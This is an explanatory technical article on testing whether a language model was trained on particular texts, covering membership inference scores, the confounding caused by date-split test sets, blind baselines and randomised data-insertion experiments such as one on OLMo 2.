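# Designing valid tests of whether a model was trained on particular data

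## What does it mean to say that a model was trained on particular data?

A training-data test uses a language model's behaviour to work out whether its developer trained it on a certain text or set of texts. Developers rarely disclose what they trained on, so outsiders usually have to infer it. Authors want such tests because they suspect AI companies of copying their books. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than one hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI, most of which challenge the training itself. People who write benchmarks, the standard exams for AI models, worry that their questions have leaked into the training data. Data protection authorities have begun to recommend such tests for judging whether a model leaks personal information, according to *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and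 colleagues, 2026).

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it) so that the tokens which actually come next in the training text become a little more probable. Training on a text therefore tends to raise the probability of that same text. The usual measure is the average log-likelihood:

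LL = (1/L) × the sum of log p(token | all the tokens before it), over the L tokens of the text.

A text's log-likelihood under a model is never above zero, and values nearer zero mean higher probabilities. Membership inference is the general name for deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, and it mostly relies on log-likelihood. But a text can have a high log-likelihood even if it wasn't in the training data. Clichés and legal boilerplate, for example, are easy to predict whether or not the developer trained the model on that particular copy.

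### Three claims that need different evidence

When people allege that a developer trained on certain data, they may mean that the developer used one document, that it used a collection, or that a benchmark score is higher than it should be.

Long exact reproduction of a single document can be enough to show that a model was trained on it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, took 200 books from Books3, a pirated corpus of nearly 200,000, and moved a 100-token window through each one. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each window and multiplied together the probabilities of the next 50. Even if each of those tokens had a probability of 90%, the product would be only about 0.5%, so ordinary unseen prose should score close to zero. They counted a passage as extracted at 0.1% or more. Llama 3.1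 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, reached that threshold across so much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that the team could generate nearly the whole book from its opening words, which chance does not explain. But most of the 14 models they tested had not memorised most of the books, so this decisive kind of evidence is usually missing.

A claim that a model was trained on a collection doesn't need any single striking passage as evidence. In an early example, *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) tested whether OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on Books3. Their suspect set (the texts alleged to have been used) was 10,000 snippets from 100 of its books. They set the threshold for a suspicious score using 50 books that ChatGPT had apparently memorised and a comparison set of 50 books first published in 2023, too late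 for the training data. In nearly 90% of the Books3 titles, more than half the snippets passed the threshold. Each snippet is weak evidence on its own, so the claim depends on pooling many of them. It is therefore only as reliable as the comparison set, and new books differ from old ones in more than their absence from the training data.

To say that a leak inflated a model's score is to claim that the model would have scored lower without it. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models a few solved benchmark questions and one unsolved one, then let them keep generating text after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers, though none of them appeared in the prompt. It did so for 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, which is very strong evidence that it had been exposed to the test. When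 the researchers marked every such question wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55. This scoring is deliberately harsh, and the lower figure does not estimate what the model would have scored without the leak. On HumanEval alone, the score drops from 100 to 3.66, but a model this strong could presumably have solved more than 4% of the problems without having seen them.

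Measuring how much training on a benchmark inflates a model's score requires a second model that did not train on the questions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small Qwen model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks after further training on a mixture that included each of them in full three times, while a copy trained on a similar amount of clean data averaged 42.5%. But in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), the gap between a contaminated and a clean model on school mathematics problems was wide just after exposure and closed as training continued, although later fine-tuning on the task could bring it back. In the experiments in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the effect similarly faded, and it was larger when the data was repeated more times. A model can therefore have trained on a benchmark and still score about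 the same as it would have without that training.

### What counts as a member

A member is a text that was in the model's training data, and a non-member is one that was not. These definitions are ambiguous when a text exists in more than one version or is partly reproduced elsewhere. A novel, for example, may exist in several editions, in translation, and in thousands of quotations on web pages. A benchmark question may also appear in the training data without its answer, a case that *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) treats separately.

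Developers who check their own data generally look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, characters or tokens. The run length was 13 words for GPT-3, 50 characters for GPT-4 and 8 tokens for Llama 3. Any length produces both false positives and false negatives. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, examined texts that the makers of the Pile, an open training corpus, had held out. In the average held-out Wikipedia article, 32.5% of the seven-word runs also occurred in the training portion, compared with 76.9% for computer code from GitHub. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, uses the term "quasi-members" for non-members that partly appear in training.

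The opposite error is to call a text absent from the training data when a close variant of it is present. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, collected the 50-token sequences it could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the sequences. The team searched the data for near-duplicates of a random sample of these and found them in every case. Deleting everything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence reduced the proportion completed to about 1%, and much of what remained was simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

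Paraphrase is harder still, because no string matches. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same task as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, and for 76% of the CodeForces competition problems. Standard filters, all combined, removed 0.57% of the matching MBPP pairs and 10.87% of the CodeForces ones. In a controlled experiment, training on such paraphrases at a realistic rate raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points on other questions from the same reasoning benchmark. A definition of "trained on" that includes paraphrases of this kind is therefore useful for interpreting benchmark scores, but it would be too loose to be much use to a novelist complaining of copying.

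The definition of membership has to fit the complaint. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), the auditor makes this choice explicit by fixing a measure of distance between texts and a tolerance. A text is a member if the training data contains anything within that tolerance of it, and a non-member otherwise. With the tolerance at zero, only exact copies count. An auditor who reports that a text was a member should also report the tolerance.

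### How would the model have behaved without the text?

Every valid test depends on some answer to this question. Even and colleagues compare two possible worlds, one in which the developer trained the model on a text and one in which it did not. The effect of training on the text is the difference between the model's scores on it in the two worlds. Only one of these worlds exists, so a test needs a stand-in for the score in the other.

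Without a comparison to text the model wasn't trained on, even perfect recitation may be no evidence of training. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues give a deliberately silly example: a model asked to repeat a passage will reproduce its training data almost flawlessly, but it will do the same with any other passage. They also give a realistic example using OLMo 2 32B, another model with public training data. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, the model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages in its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages outside it. About a quarter of the apparent recall was therefore text the model could predict without having trained on it. Qin and colleagues' results show the same problem with WinoGrande, a benchmark built from pairs of sentences that differ in one word. All four of their models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of it, including two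 that recited almost nothing elsewhere, because a model given one sentence of a pair in its prompt can write the other without having memorized it.

### What the auditor has to work with

The best case is access to the training corpus. The auditor can search it, and only the definition of a match remains in dispute.

The next best option is access to the model's weights ("white-box" access), which allows any measurement, including those that require further training. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) reward a model for reconstructing the suspect texts, then compare how well it reconstructs each one, on the theory that texts it was trained on are easier to reconstruct. Their method beat the second-best method by 10.7% on average.

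An auditor with "grey-box" access sees token probabilities but not weights. Commercial services increasingly withhold these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints it could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned them on request. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google gave developers probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, OpenAI gave none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic had never given any.

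An auditor who can see only the text a model generates has "black-box" access. This access can still support a claim about one document. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering four whole books nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To detect weaker memorization, the auditor has to estimate the model's word probabilities by sampling. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) ask a model for the next word up to 100 times at each position and count how often it gives the right word or a closely related one. This takes many queries and gives a noisier estimate than reading the probabilities directly.

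Four basic scores recur throughout the literature, and all of them start from token probabilities:

- **Loss** is the average log-likelihood with its sign reversed; a low loss points towards membership.
- **Loss adjusted for compressibility** divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard file-compression program, so that repetitive text gains less from being easy to predict.
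- **Min-K%** averages the log-likelihood of only the least probable tokens (Shi and colleagues used the lowest 20%), on the theory that unseen text contains a few surprising words and familiar text fewer.
- **Ratio to a reference model** compares the probability of the text under the suspect model with its probability under a second model that did not train on it; on the log scale this is a subtraction.

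Using a reference model is the most direct attempt to approximate how the suspect model would behave if it had not been trained on the data in question. Duan and colleagues found it hard to choose a good one, since its training data should be similar to the suspect model's but hardly overlap with it. Companies that collect text from the same web end up with much of the same text.

### Errors, AUC and power

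A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the developer did not train on the text. The p-value is the probability, if that hypothesis is true, of a score at least as high as the one observed. Suppose an auditor has scores for 100 comparable non-members, and two of them score at least as high as the suspect text. Including the suspect text in both counts gives a p-value of 3/101, or about 0.03. The auditor flags the text if the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, often 0.05.

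The invented counts below come from trying such a test on 200 texts whose status the auditor already knows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Non-members | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, here 30/100, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, here 5/100, or 5%. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

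AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises a score's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If the flag were the only score, the table would give an AUC of 0.625. Real scores often do worse on single texts. Duan and colleagues tested five standard methods on models trained on the Pile, using held-out Pile texts as non-members, and the AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code.

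Power is the chance that a test detects training that did take place. For single texts at the threshold in the table, it is the same 30%. A collection-level test, which pools evidence over many texts, can have high power even when the AUC for single texts is barely above 0.5, because small differences add up over thousands of texts. Pooling also accumulates small differences that have nothing to do with training.

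### Confounding

Suppose a hospital finds that patients who take a heart tablet die sooner than those who don't. Doctors prescribe the tablet mainly to older people, who die sooner with or without it. Age is a confounder because it affects both who gets the tablet and how soon they die, so it can make a harmless or even helpful drug look dangerous. In a randomised trial, a coin toss decides who gets the tablet, so the two groups are alike, on average, in age and everything else.

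In an audit, inclusion in the training data is the treatment and the model's score is the outcome. The developer chose which texts to collect, so inclusion was not random. If the included texts, called members, are older, better known or more formulaic than the comparison set, they may score higher for that reason alone. Researchers call such a systematic difference between the two sets a distribution shift. It also undermines the error rates, because a false positive rate of 5% measured on one kind of non-member may not hold for another.

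A test can mislead even when members and non-members match in topic, date and length. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) changed one word in each of 92 member sentences, producing versions that occurred nowhere in the training corpus. A test that picked the sentence with the lower loss in each pair would have chosen the original more than nine times in ten. If training caused this gap in loss, the gap should have been wider for sentences with more copies in the corpus. Up to about a thousand copies, it did not widen in the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and did not clearly widen in the one with 13 billion. The gap probably arose because the author's own word fits the sentence better than the substitute.

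## Why does comparing older text with newer text give false positives?

To check whether a membership test works, researchers have to try it on texts when they already know whether each one was in the training data. Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers often go by dates. A model released in 2022 cannot have been trained on an article written in 2023, so that article is certain to be a non-member. For members, researchers take older text from a source that almost every developer uses, such as Wikipedia. They score all the texts and report how well the score separates old from new. But older and newer texts differ in many ways that would affect the score even if the model had trained on neither.

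### How the date split works

Shi and colleagues built the best-known test set of this kind, WikiMIA, in 2023. They collected 394 Wikipedia event pages created after the start of 2023 and randomly picked another 394 from before 2017. They cut the pages to lengths between 32 and 256 words and scored them with models such as LLaMA and GPT-NeoX. Their Min-K% score reached an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for plain loss. The design was attractive because a model can't be trained on a report of an event that hasn't happened yet, the same pages work for any model built between the two dates, and a program can collect new pages automatically.

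"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" set the threshold for its Books3 test using memorised books and new books, so these two groups also differed in publication date. Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.88 on them.

Even and colleagues' two possible worlds, one with training on a text and one without, help to show what a date split measures:

average score of old texts − average score of new texts = effect of training on the old texts + gap there would have been without that training

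The researcher wants to measure only the effect of training on the text. If older text is easier for the model to predict for other reasons, the AUC can be high even when that effect is zero.

Suppose a model's training data ends in 2020 and leaves out one article about the 2012 Olympics. The data contains thousands of other pages that name the same athletes, venues and records, so the model gives the words of the missing article fairly high probabilities. The data has no reports of results from the 2024 Olympics, so the model gives the words of an article about those Games lower probabilities. A test that compares older text with newer text counts this difference as evidence that the model trained on the 2012 article, which is a false positive.

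Duan and colleagues measured how much held-out and newer arXiv papers overlap with the Pile's training portion. In the average paper that the Pile's makers held out, 39.3% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training portion. For papers posted in August 2020, just after the Pile's arXiv collection ended, the average was 22.7%.

### What happens when the dates match

The Pile's held-out texts make it possible to check how much of a test's apparent success comes from dates. The makers set these texts aside at random, so they cover the same period as the rest. Duan and colleagues scored them with Pythia, a family of open models whose developer trained them on the Pile. They then kept the same pool of Wikipedia members but replaced the held-out articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards. These are the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model:

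| Score | Non-members from the same period | Non-members from August 2023 on |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to a reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Loss adjusted for compressibility | 0.524 | 0.607 |

The model had trained on the members in both columns. Only the choice of non-members changed, so that choice accounts for the rise.

The gap also grew as the non-members became more recent. On arXiv papers, with the members fixed, the AUC was 0.723 when the non-members dated from August 2020 and 0.795 when they dated from June 2023. A decline in shared phrases explains only part of this increase, because the proportion of the non-members' seven-word runs that also appeared in the training data fell only slightly over those three years, from 22.7% to 20.5%. Duan and colleagues suspect that changing research topics, new terminology and the years in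 citations explain much of the rest.

The same paper also measured how this affects an auditor's error rate. The team set each score's threshold to flag 1% of the newer Wikipedia articles, then applied it to non-members from the same period as the members. It flagged between 7.5% and 10.3% of them, depending on the score. Thresholds set to flag 5% of the newer articles flagged between 17.6% and 24.3% of these non-members. An auditor who calibrates on newer text and then tests older text will wrongly accuse the developer several times more often than the stated rate implies, and cannot measure how much more often without non-members from the same period.

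Shi and colleagues' book test compares older text with newer text, since most of the suspect books were older and the only non-members were new books. Their result may still be right about GPT-3. But the test included no older books known to be absent from the training data, so it cannot show how many such books it would have wrongly flagged.

### Separating the sets without the model

A blind baseline is a classifier that tries to tell members from non-members using only their text, not the model under test. It therefore cannot detect training, and its AUC should be about 0.5 if the two sets are comparable.

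In *SoK*, Meeus and colleagues used a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. It was a random forest of 500 small decision trees that vote on the answer. It used only words that appeared in at least 5% of the documents, and was trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the other 20%. On the 32-word version of WikiMIA it reached an AUC of 0.988, and the most useful words were years such as 2014 and 2023. On BookMIA, the public version of Shi and colleagues' book test, it reached 0.937. The useful words there included "didn" and "wasn", which were left over from contractions that were formatted differently in the older and newer books.

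Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found that blind methods, which don't consult the model, beat the best published attack on all eight test sets they examined. One of these methods, which needs no training, labels a WikiMIA text a member if the latest date in the text is before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, this rule caught 52.3% of the members, a bag-of-words classifier caught 94.7%, and the best attack that consulted a model caught 43.2%.

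The next table gives AUCs for the main date splits, with a random split of the Pile's Wikipedia articles for comparison.

| Test set | Members / non-members | Best attack using the model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Created before 2017 / after the start of 2023 | 0.839 | 0.988 to 0.994 (*SoK*) |
| BookMIA | Memorised books / books from 2023 | 0.880 | 0.914 (Das and colleagues); 0.937 (*SoK*) |
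| Temporal Wikipedia | Before March 2020 / from August 2023 | 0.796 | 0.799 (Das and colleagues) |
| arXiv, full papers | Before March 2023 / March 2023 | 0.678 | 0.690 (*SoK*); 0.723 (Das and colleagues) |
| Project Gutenberg | Added to the site before / after February 2019 | 0.856 | 0.997 (*SoK*) |
| Pile Wikipedia, random split | Same period | 0.579 | 0.516 (*SoK*) |

The people who built the Gutenberg set anticipated this problem and used only books originally published between 1850 and 1910, so members and non-members were equally old and differed only in when they were added to the Project Gutenberg website. But the site had changed its template in the meantime. Das and colleagues found that links in the preface that once ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Even without the first and last tenth of each book, where most of the template text sits, the classifier in *SoK* had an AUC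 of 0.889. The words that then distinguished the two groups included racist terms and old spellings such as "mediæval", both more common in the books added earlier.

Narrowing the time gap helps more, and it removes most of the apparent ability to detect membership. One arXiv set compares papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, the months on either side of a training cutoff. The March papers were still about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a string associated with a computer vision conference whose deadline fell in the same month. Das and colleagues looked instead for rare words that suggested membership, and identified 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best attack. That difference is too small to mean much, and neither method does much better than chance.

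A bag-of-words classifier's win over the published attacks doesn't prove that the attacks were detecting dates. The classifier is trained on labelled examples of members and non-members, so it should exploit the dates better than most published attacks, which simply apply a threshold to one score. Das and colleagues' date rule partly answers this objection, since it learns nothing from labels. Testing the attacks on texts with matching dates gives better evidence. Besides Duan and colleagues' results, *SoK* reports a trial of five newer methods on same-period texts from the Pile, excluding computer code. None did significantly better than guessing, although their inventors had reported high AUCs on date splits.

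### Building and reading a blind baseline

The classifier needs labelled texts from both sets and must be tested on texts it has not seen, since it can memorise its training examples. Related texts should be kept in the same portion of the data, either training or test. If passages from one novel appear in both portions, the classifier can succeed by recognising the characters' names. When Das and colleagues repeated their BookMIA experiment with no author in both portions, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803. The lower figure better estimates how far the two sets differ in general, and it is still much too high for a valid test.

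Trying several classifiers is worthwhile because each picks up different clues. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, represented texts in four ways: as word counts, as counts that give rare words more weight, and as numerical summaries from two older language tools, Word2Vec and BERT. They trained three kinds of classifier on 4,000 members and 4,000 non-members, tested them on 1,000 more of each, and reported the best AUC for each representation. Pythia's developer had trained it on the Pile in shuffled order. Text before a certain point in training counted as members and text after it as non-members, so chance alone decided which set a text fell into. The four AUCs lay between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on the same sets, across five model sizes.

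Whether an AUC slightly above 0.5 matters depends on the number of test texts. For a classifier that is only guessing, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

for m members and n non-members, if the texts are independent. With 1,000 of each this comes to 0.013, which agrees with the errors Wang and colleagues report. An AUC of 0.55 would then be a clear warning. With 40 of each the standard error is 0.065, so even an AUC of 0.6 could easily be luck, and a "pass" on such a small sample is worth little.

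AUC can also hide a difference that affects only a few texts. The researchers who built LAION-MI, a set of images and captions, filtered it until members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. However, they had written the non-members' English captions with a translation program whose vocabulary lacked certain characters, such as the non-breaking space. By searching for rare strings of characters, Das and colleagues caught 8.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, whereas the best attack had caught 2.5%. An auditor should therefore check the true positive rate at a strict threshold as well as the AUC, and read the list of words that distinguish members from non-members, which often shows what went wrong.

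If a blind classifier clearly separates the two sets, a gap in the model's scores between them is not evidence that it trained on the suspect texts, though it may well have. This is true even if an attack scores a little higher than the blind baseline. For example, *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reports a blind AUC of 0.577 on a set called WikiMIA-hard, where the best published attack reached 0.640. That difference is not necessarily due to memorisation, because a large language model is sensitive to many more features of a text than a simple classifier is, and the sets may differ in ways the classifier cannot detect.

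For the same reason, a pass does not prove that the sets are comparable. *SoK* describes the bag-of-words result as a lower bound, since a more advanced classifier might find subtler differences. The sets can also differ in ways that word counts miss but that still affect the model's score. For example, if two sets of exam questions share topics and vocabulary but one is harder, a word-count classifier might find no difference, while the model gives lower probabilities to the answers in the harder set. The one-word edits in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* are a similar real case, since loss separated them from the originals even though the vocabulary was almost identical.

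Filtering a test set can create a difference between members and non-members. Because the Pile's held-out texts overlap with its training portion, Duan and colleagues dropped every non-member that shared more than 20% of its seven-word runs with that portion. On biomedical papers, the AUC of Min-K% rose from 0.512 to 0.792. They warned against building test sets this way, because it keeps only the non-members least like the training data. The bag-of-words classifier in *SoK* also detected the difference, with an AUC of 0.783 on the filtered papers, compared with 0.508 under a milder filter that removed only texts with more than 80% overlap in 13-word runs.

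### Do researchers still use date splits?

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, a 2025 paper on detecting training data from generated text alone, still uses WikiMIA and an updated version, WikiMIA-24. It acknowledges that both probably suffer from a shift over time, but keeps them because hardly any other test sets work for OpenAI's closed models. That constraint is real, but the results are still hard to interpret. On WikiMIA-24, Emelyanov and colleagues obtained a blind AUC of 0.999, against 0.998 for the best published attack.

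Papers on new detectors still report results on WikiMIA. *PDR* (2026) and *Gap-K%* (2026) both do, and each also uses a harder set whose members and non-members share a source. On the original WikiMIA texts, *Gap-K%* reports an AUC 2.1 to 2.6 percentage points higher than that of an earlier method, Min-K%++.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) corrects the loss for a text's predictability by using entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The method subtracts half the entropy from the loss at each token, then averages the results over the first appearance of each distinct token. A low loss is therefore stronger evidence that the text was in the training data when the model was unsure what would come next.

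Ke and colleagues' main results come from two date splits, WikiMIA and StackMIAsub, which consists of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Their new score has the highest average AUC on both, at 0.696 and 0.628. All seven rival methods query a model. The bag-of-words classifier in *SoK*, which does not, had already reached at least 0.988 on WikiMIA and 0.612 on StackMIAsub. Ke and colleagues also tested their score on MIMIR, the same-period sets that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile. They write that MIMIR reduces differences in date and distribution, but put the MIMIR results in an appendix for lack of space.

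The choice of test sets also conflicts with the paper's own mathematical argument. The argument that the correction sharpens the contrast between members and non-members assumes that both are random draws from the same distribution, and a date split violates that assumption. The correction may still be a good idea. In a further experiment, the team divided 111 recent WikiMIA texts at random and trained a small model on half of them. The average gap in their score between the two halves was 0.033 before training and 2.723 after 16 passes, so the score does respond to training. But 16 passes over 56 short texts is far more exposure than most text gets in the training of a large model, which usually takes about one pass over the data.

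Other recent work avoids the date split. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, study models further trained on a small dataset, and take 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from the same source. Their method reaches an AUC of 0.984 on Wikipedia text after GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained for three passes over the data. A detector can therefore score highly without relying on dates if the training leaves a strong enough trace. For text from a model's original training, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides sets matched on date, quality and vocabulary, and a deliberately mismatched version for measuring how much a detector gains from the mismatch.

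## What does a randomised experiment on training data show?

Date splits fail because members and non-members differ before training. In a randomised experiment, researchers collect the texts first and then choose at random which ones go into the training data, so the two groups differ only by chance. An outside auditor cannot do this with a finished model, but these experiments show the auditor how large a trace training leaves and which comparisons can detect it.

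### Inclusion as a treatment

Even and colleagues write their two possible worlds in the notation of clinical trials. Each text has two potential outcomes: Y(1), its score if the developer trained on it, and Y(0), its score otherwise. The target is the average treatment effect:

average effect = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

taken over a stated population of texts, such as arXiv papers. The effect on a single text stays unknown, but if inclusion is random, a researcher can estimate the average by subtracting the mean score of the excluded texts from the mean score of the included ones.

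Suppose a piece of legal boilerplate would score −1.50 if a model trained on it and −1.52 if it didn't, and a poem would score −3.40 and −3.44. Training then raises the score by 0.03 on average. If a developer includes the boilerplate and leaves out the poem, their scores differ by 1.94, almost entirely because boilerplate is easier to predict. If a researcher instead tosses a coin to decide whether to include each of many such texts, about half of each kind lands in each group. The group averages are then roughly −2.45 and −2.48, and their difference is close to the true effect of 0.03.

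### Many runs, one run or none

The cleanest design uses a new training run for every text. The researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to include a text in the training data, trains a model, and scores the text with it, then repeats this with another text and a new model. Even and colleagues call this the multi-run regime, and it is an ordinary randomised trial. With n texts, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. However, the design takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, which is too expensive for a large model.

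Researchers have come closest to a randomised experiment on training data with small models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on more than 20 billion tokens. They used these models to run LiRA, one of the strongest membership tests, which compares a text's score with the scores it gets from the reference models. The test worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

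Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of training on a single passage. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2 from scratch, using eight random seeds and four versions of the data that differed only in one row of one batch, early in training. In two of the versions, that row contained a different fluent 194-token passage, so models trained on one passage could serve as the comparison for the other. Fifty steps later, models trained on a passage gave it a higher log-likelihood than models trained on the other passage did, by 0.039 nats (natural-log units) per token for one passage and 0.044 for the other. By the end of training, at step 9,536, neither difference was detectable. The experiment could have detected an effect as small as 0.025 for one passage, so that effect had clearly faded, but the limit for the other was 0.079, so a small effect may have remained.

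The choice of comparison mattered even in a randomised experiment. At the end of training, the largest difference between a model and its untouched twin, 0.052 nats, was on a passage that neither had trained on, because any change to the data, however small, slightly alters the training run. If Speck and Shepard had compared each model only with its twin, they would have mistaken this difference for an effect of training on the passage.

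The one-run regime takes much less compute. The researcher tosses a coin for each of n texts, adds every text that gets heads to the training data, and trains one model. Inclusion is still random, but including one text can now affect another's score. Statisticians call this interference, and the standard example is a vaccine trial, where unvaccinated people catch the disease less often because their neighbours are vaccinated. In a language model, a text that was left out may still become easier to predict because the model trained on similar texts that were included.

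Even and colleagues work out when interference is harmless for a test based on loss. Leaving aside a factor for the desired level of confidence, the error in the estimated effect is at most of the order of

1/√n + α√n + β√n

where α is the most that replacing one training text can change the expected loss on a fresh text, and β is the most it can change the loss on any other training text. More texts reduce the first term and enlarge the other two. With 10,000 texts, √n is 100, so α and β must each be 0.0001 or less for either term to stay below about 0.01. Such small values are provable for some simple models, and for α also under certain conditions on how the training algorithm works and when it stops. For a large language model they are an assumption.

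Researchers can check, at least roughly, whether experiments that share a training run affect one another's results. *Train Once, Answer All* combined ten experiments in one run. Before that run, the researchers took a partly trained model, continued training it on one experiment's data at a time, and measured the outcomes of the others. They found no detectable interference, although the method did not suit one of the ten experiments. They did find interference between benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Interference is therefore most worrying when the texts are similar, as they usually are in an audit.

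In the zero-run regime, the evaluator takes a finished model and gathers texts believed to be members and non-members of its training data. Every date split works this way. Such a study is observational and has both interference and confounding. The evaluator has to correct for the confounding afterwards, for example by weighting the non-members to resemble the members.

### The OLMo 2 experiment

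The most detailed one-run experiment on real documents is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026). They used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which publishes its training data and the random seeds that fix the data's order. AI2 had trained the model on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final stage called mid-training. Banaei and colleagues repeated only the mid-training, starting from the same weights and using the same data in the same order, except that they replaced 0.197% of the 4,096-token chunks with documents of their own. AI2's released model was the control, representing the case in which the developer did not train on those documents.

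The documents were mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. Within each source, the team grouped documents by length, sorted them by how well the model could predict them before mid-training, and paired neighbours, which gave 7,814 pairs. A coin toss decided which document in each pair was inserted into the training data and which was held out. The coin toss alone would make the two groups similar on average. Matching also makes the two documents in each pair similar, which reduces noise.

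The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and the model had not been trained on either document before. To check for earlier exposure, the team searched all the released training data for any run of 40 or more words shared with a candidate document, and replaced 156 candidates that had one. The remaining pairs tested special cases, such as repeated copies and edited versions of pages that were already in the training data.

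The calculation has two steps. A document's gain is the difference between its average log-likelihoods under the two models:

gain(d) = LL(d) under the retrained model − LL(d) under AI2's model

The estimated effect of membership is the average, over all pairs, of the difference in gain:

effect = average of [gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner)]

The first subtraction removes most of what makes a document easy or hard to predict. The second removes the effect of any other change between the two models, provided that the change affected both partners equally on average.

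The effect was +0.0221 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229), which means that training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs.

The coin tosses also make a significance test possible. If insertion had no effect, swapping the labels within a pair would only reverse the sign of that pair's difference, and either sign would be equally likely. The team flipped the signs at random 100,000 times and recalculated the average each time. None of these averages reached the real one, which was 40 standard deviations from zero. The test needs no assumption about how scores are distributed, because the researchers know exactly how they assigned the documents.

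### One document or a whole collection

Single documents were hard to detect despite the clear average effect. When Banaei and colleagues ranked all the documents by gain, the AUC was 0.767. They caught only 3.8% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.19% at a rate of 0.1%. If members were rare among the documents screened, most of those flagged would be non-members.

The effect varies widely across pairs, with a mean difference in gain of 0.0221 and a standard deviation of 0.0309. Training raised the members' scores slightly, but members' and non-members' scores still overlapped almost completely. Using more of a document soon stops helping. For arXiv papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 with only the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, and including the rest of the paper did not measurably improve it.

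Adding more documents does help, because the variation averages out. The number of pairs needed for a test with 80% power at the 5% level is approximately

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

where d is the mean difference divided by its standard deviation, and the two constants come from the normal distribution. Here d is about 0.71, which gives 13 pairs. When the team repeatedly drew 13 pairs at random from the real data, the test detected training in 81% of the draws. Even without pairing, comparing the average gain of 20 members with that of 20 non-members gave an AUC of 0.990.

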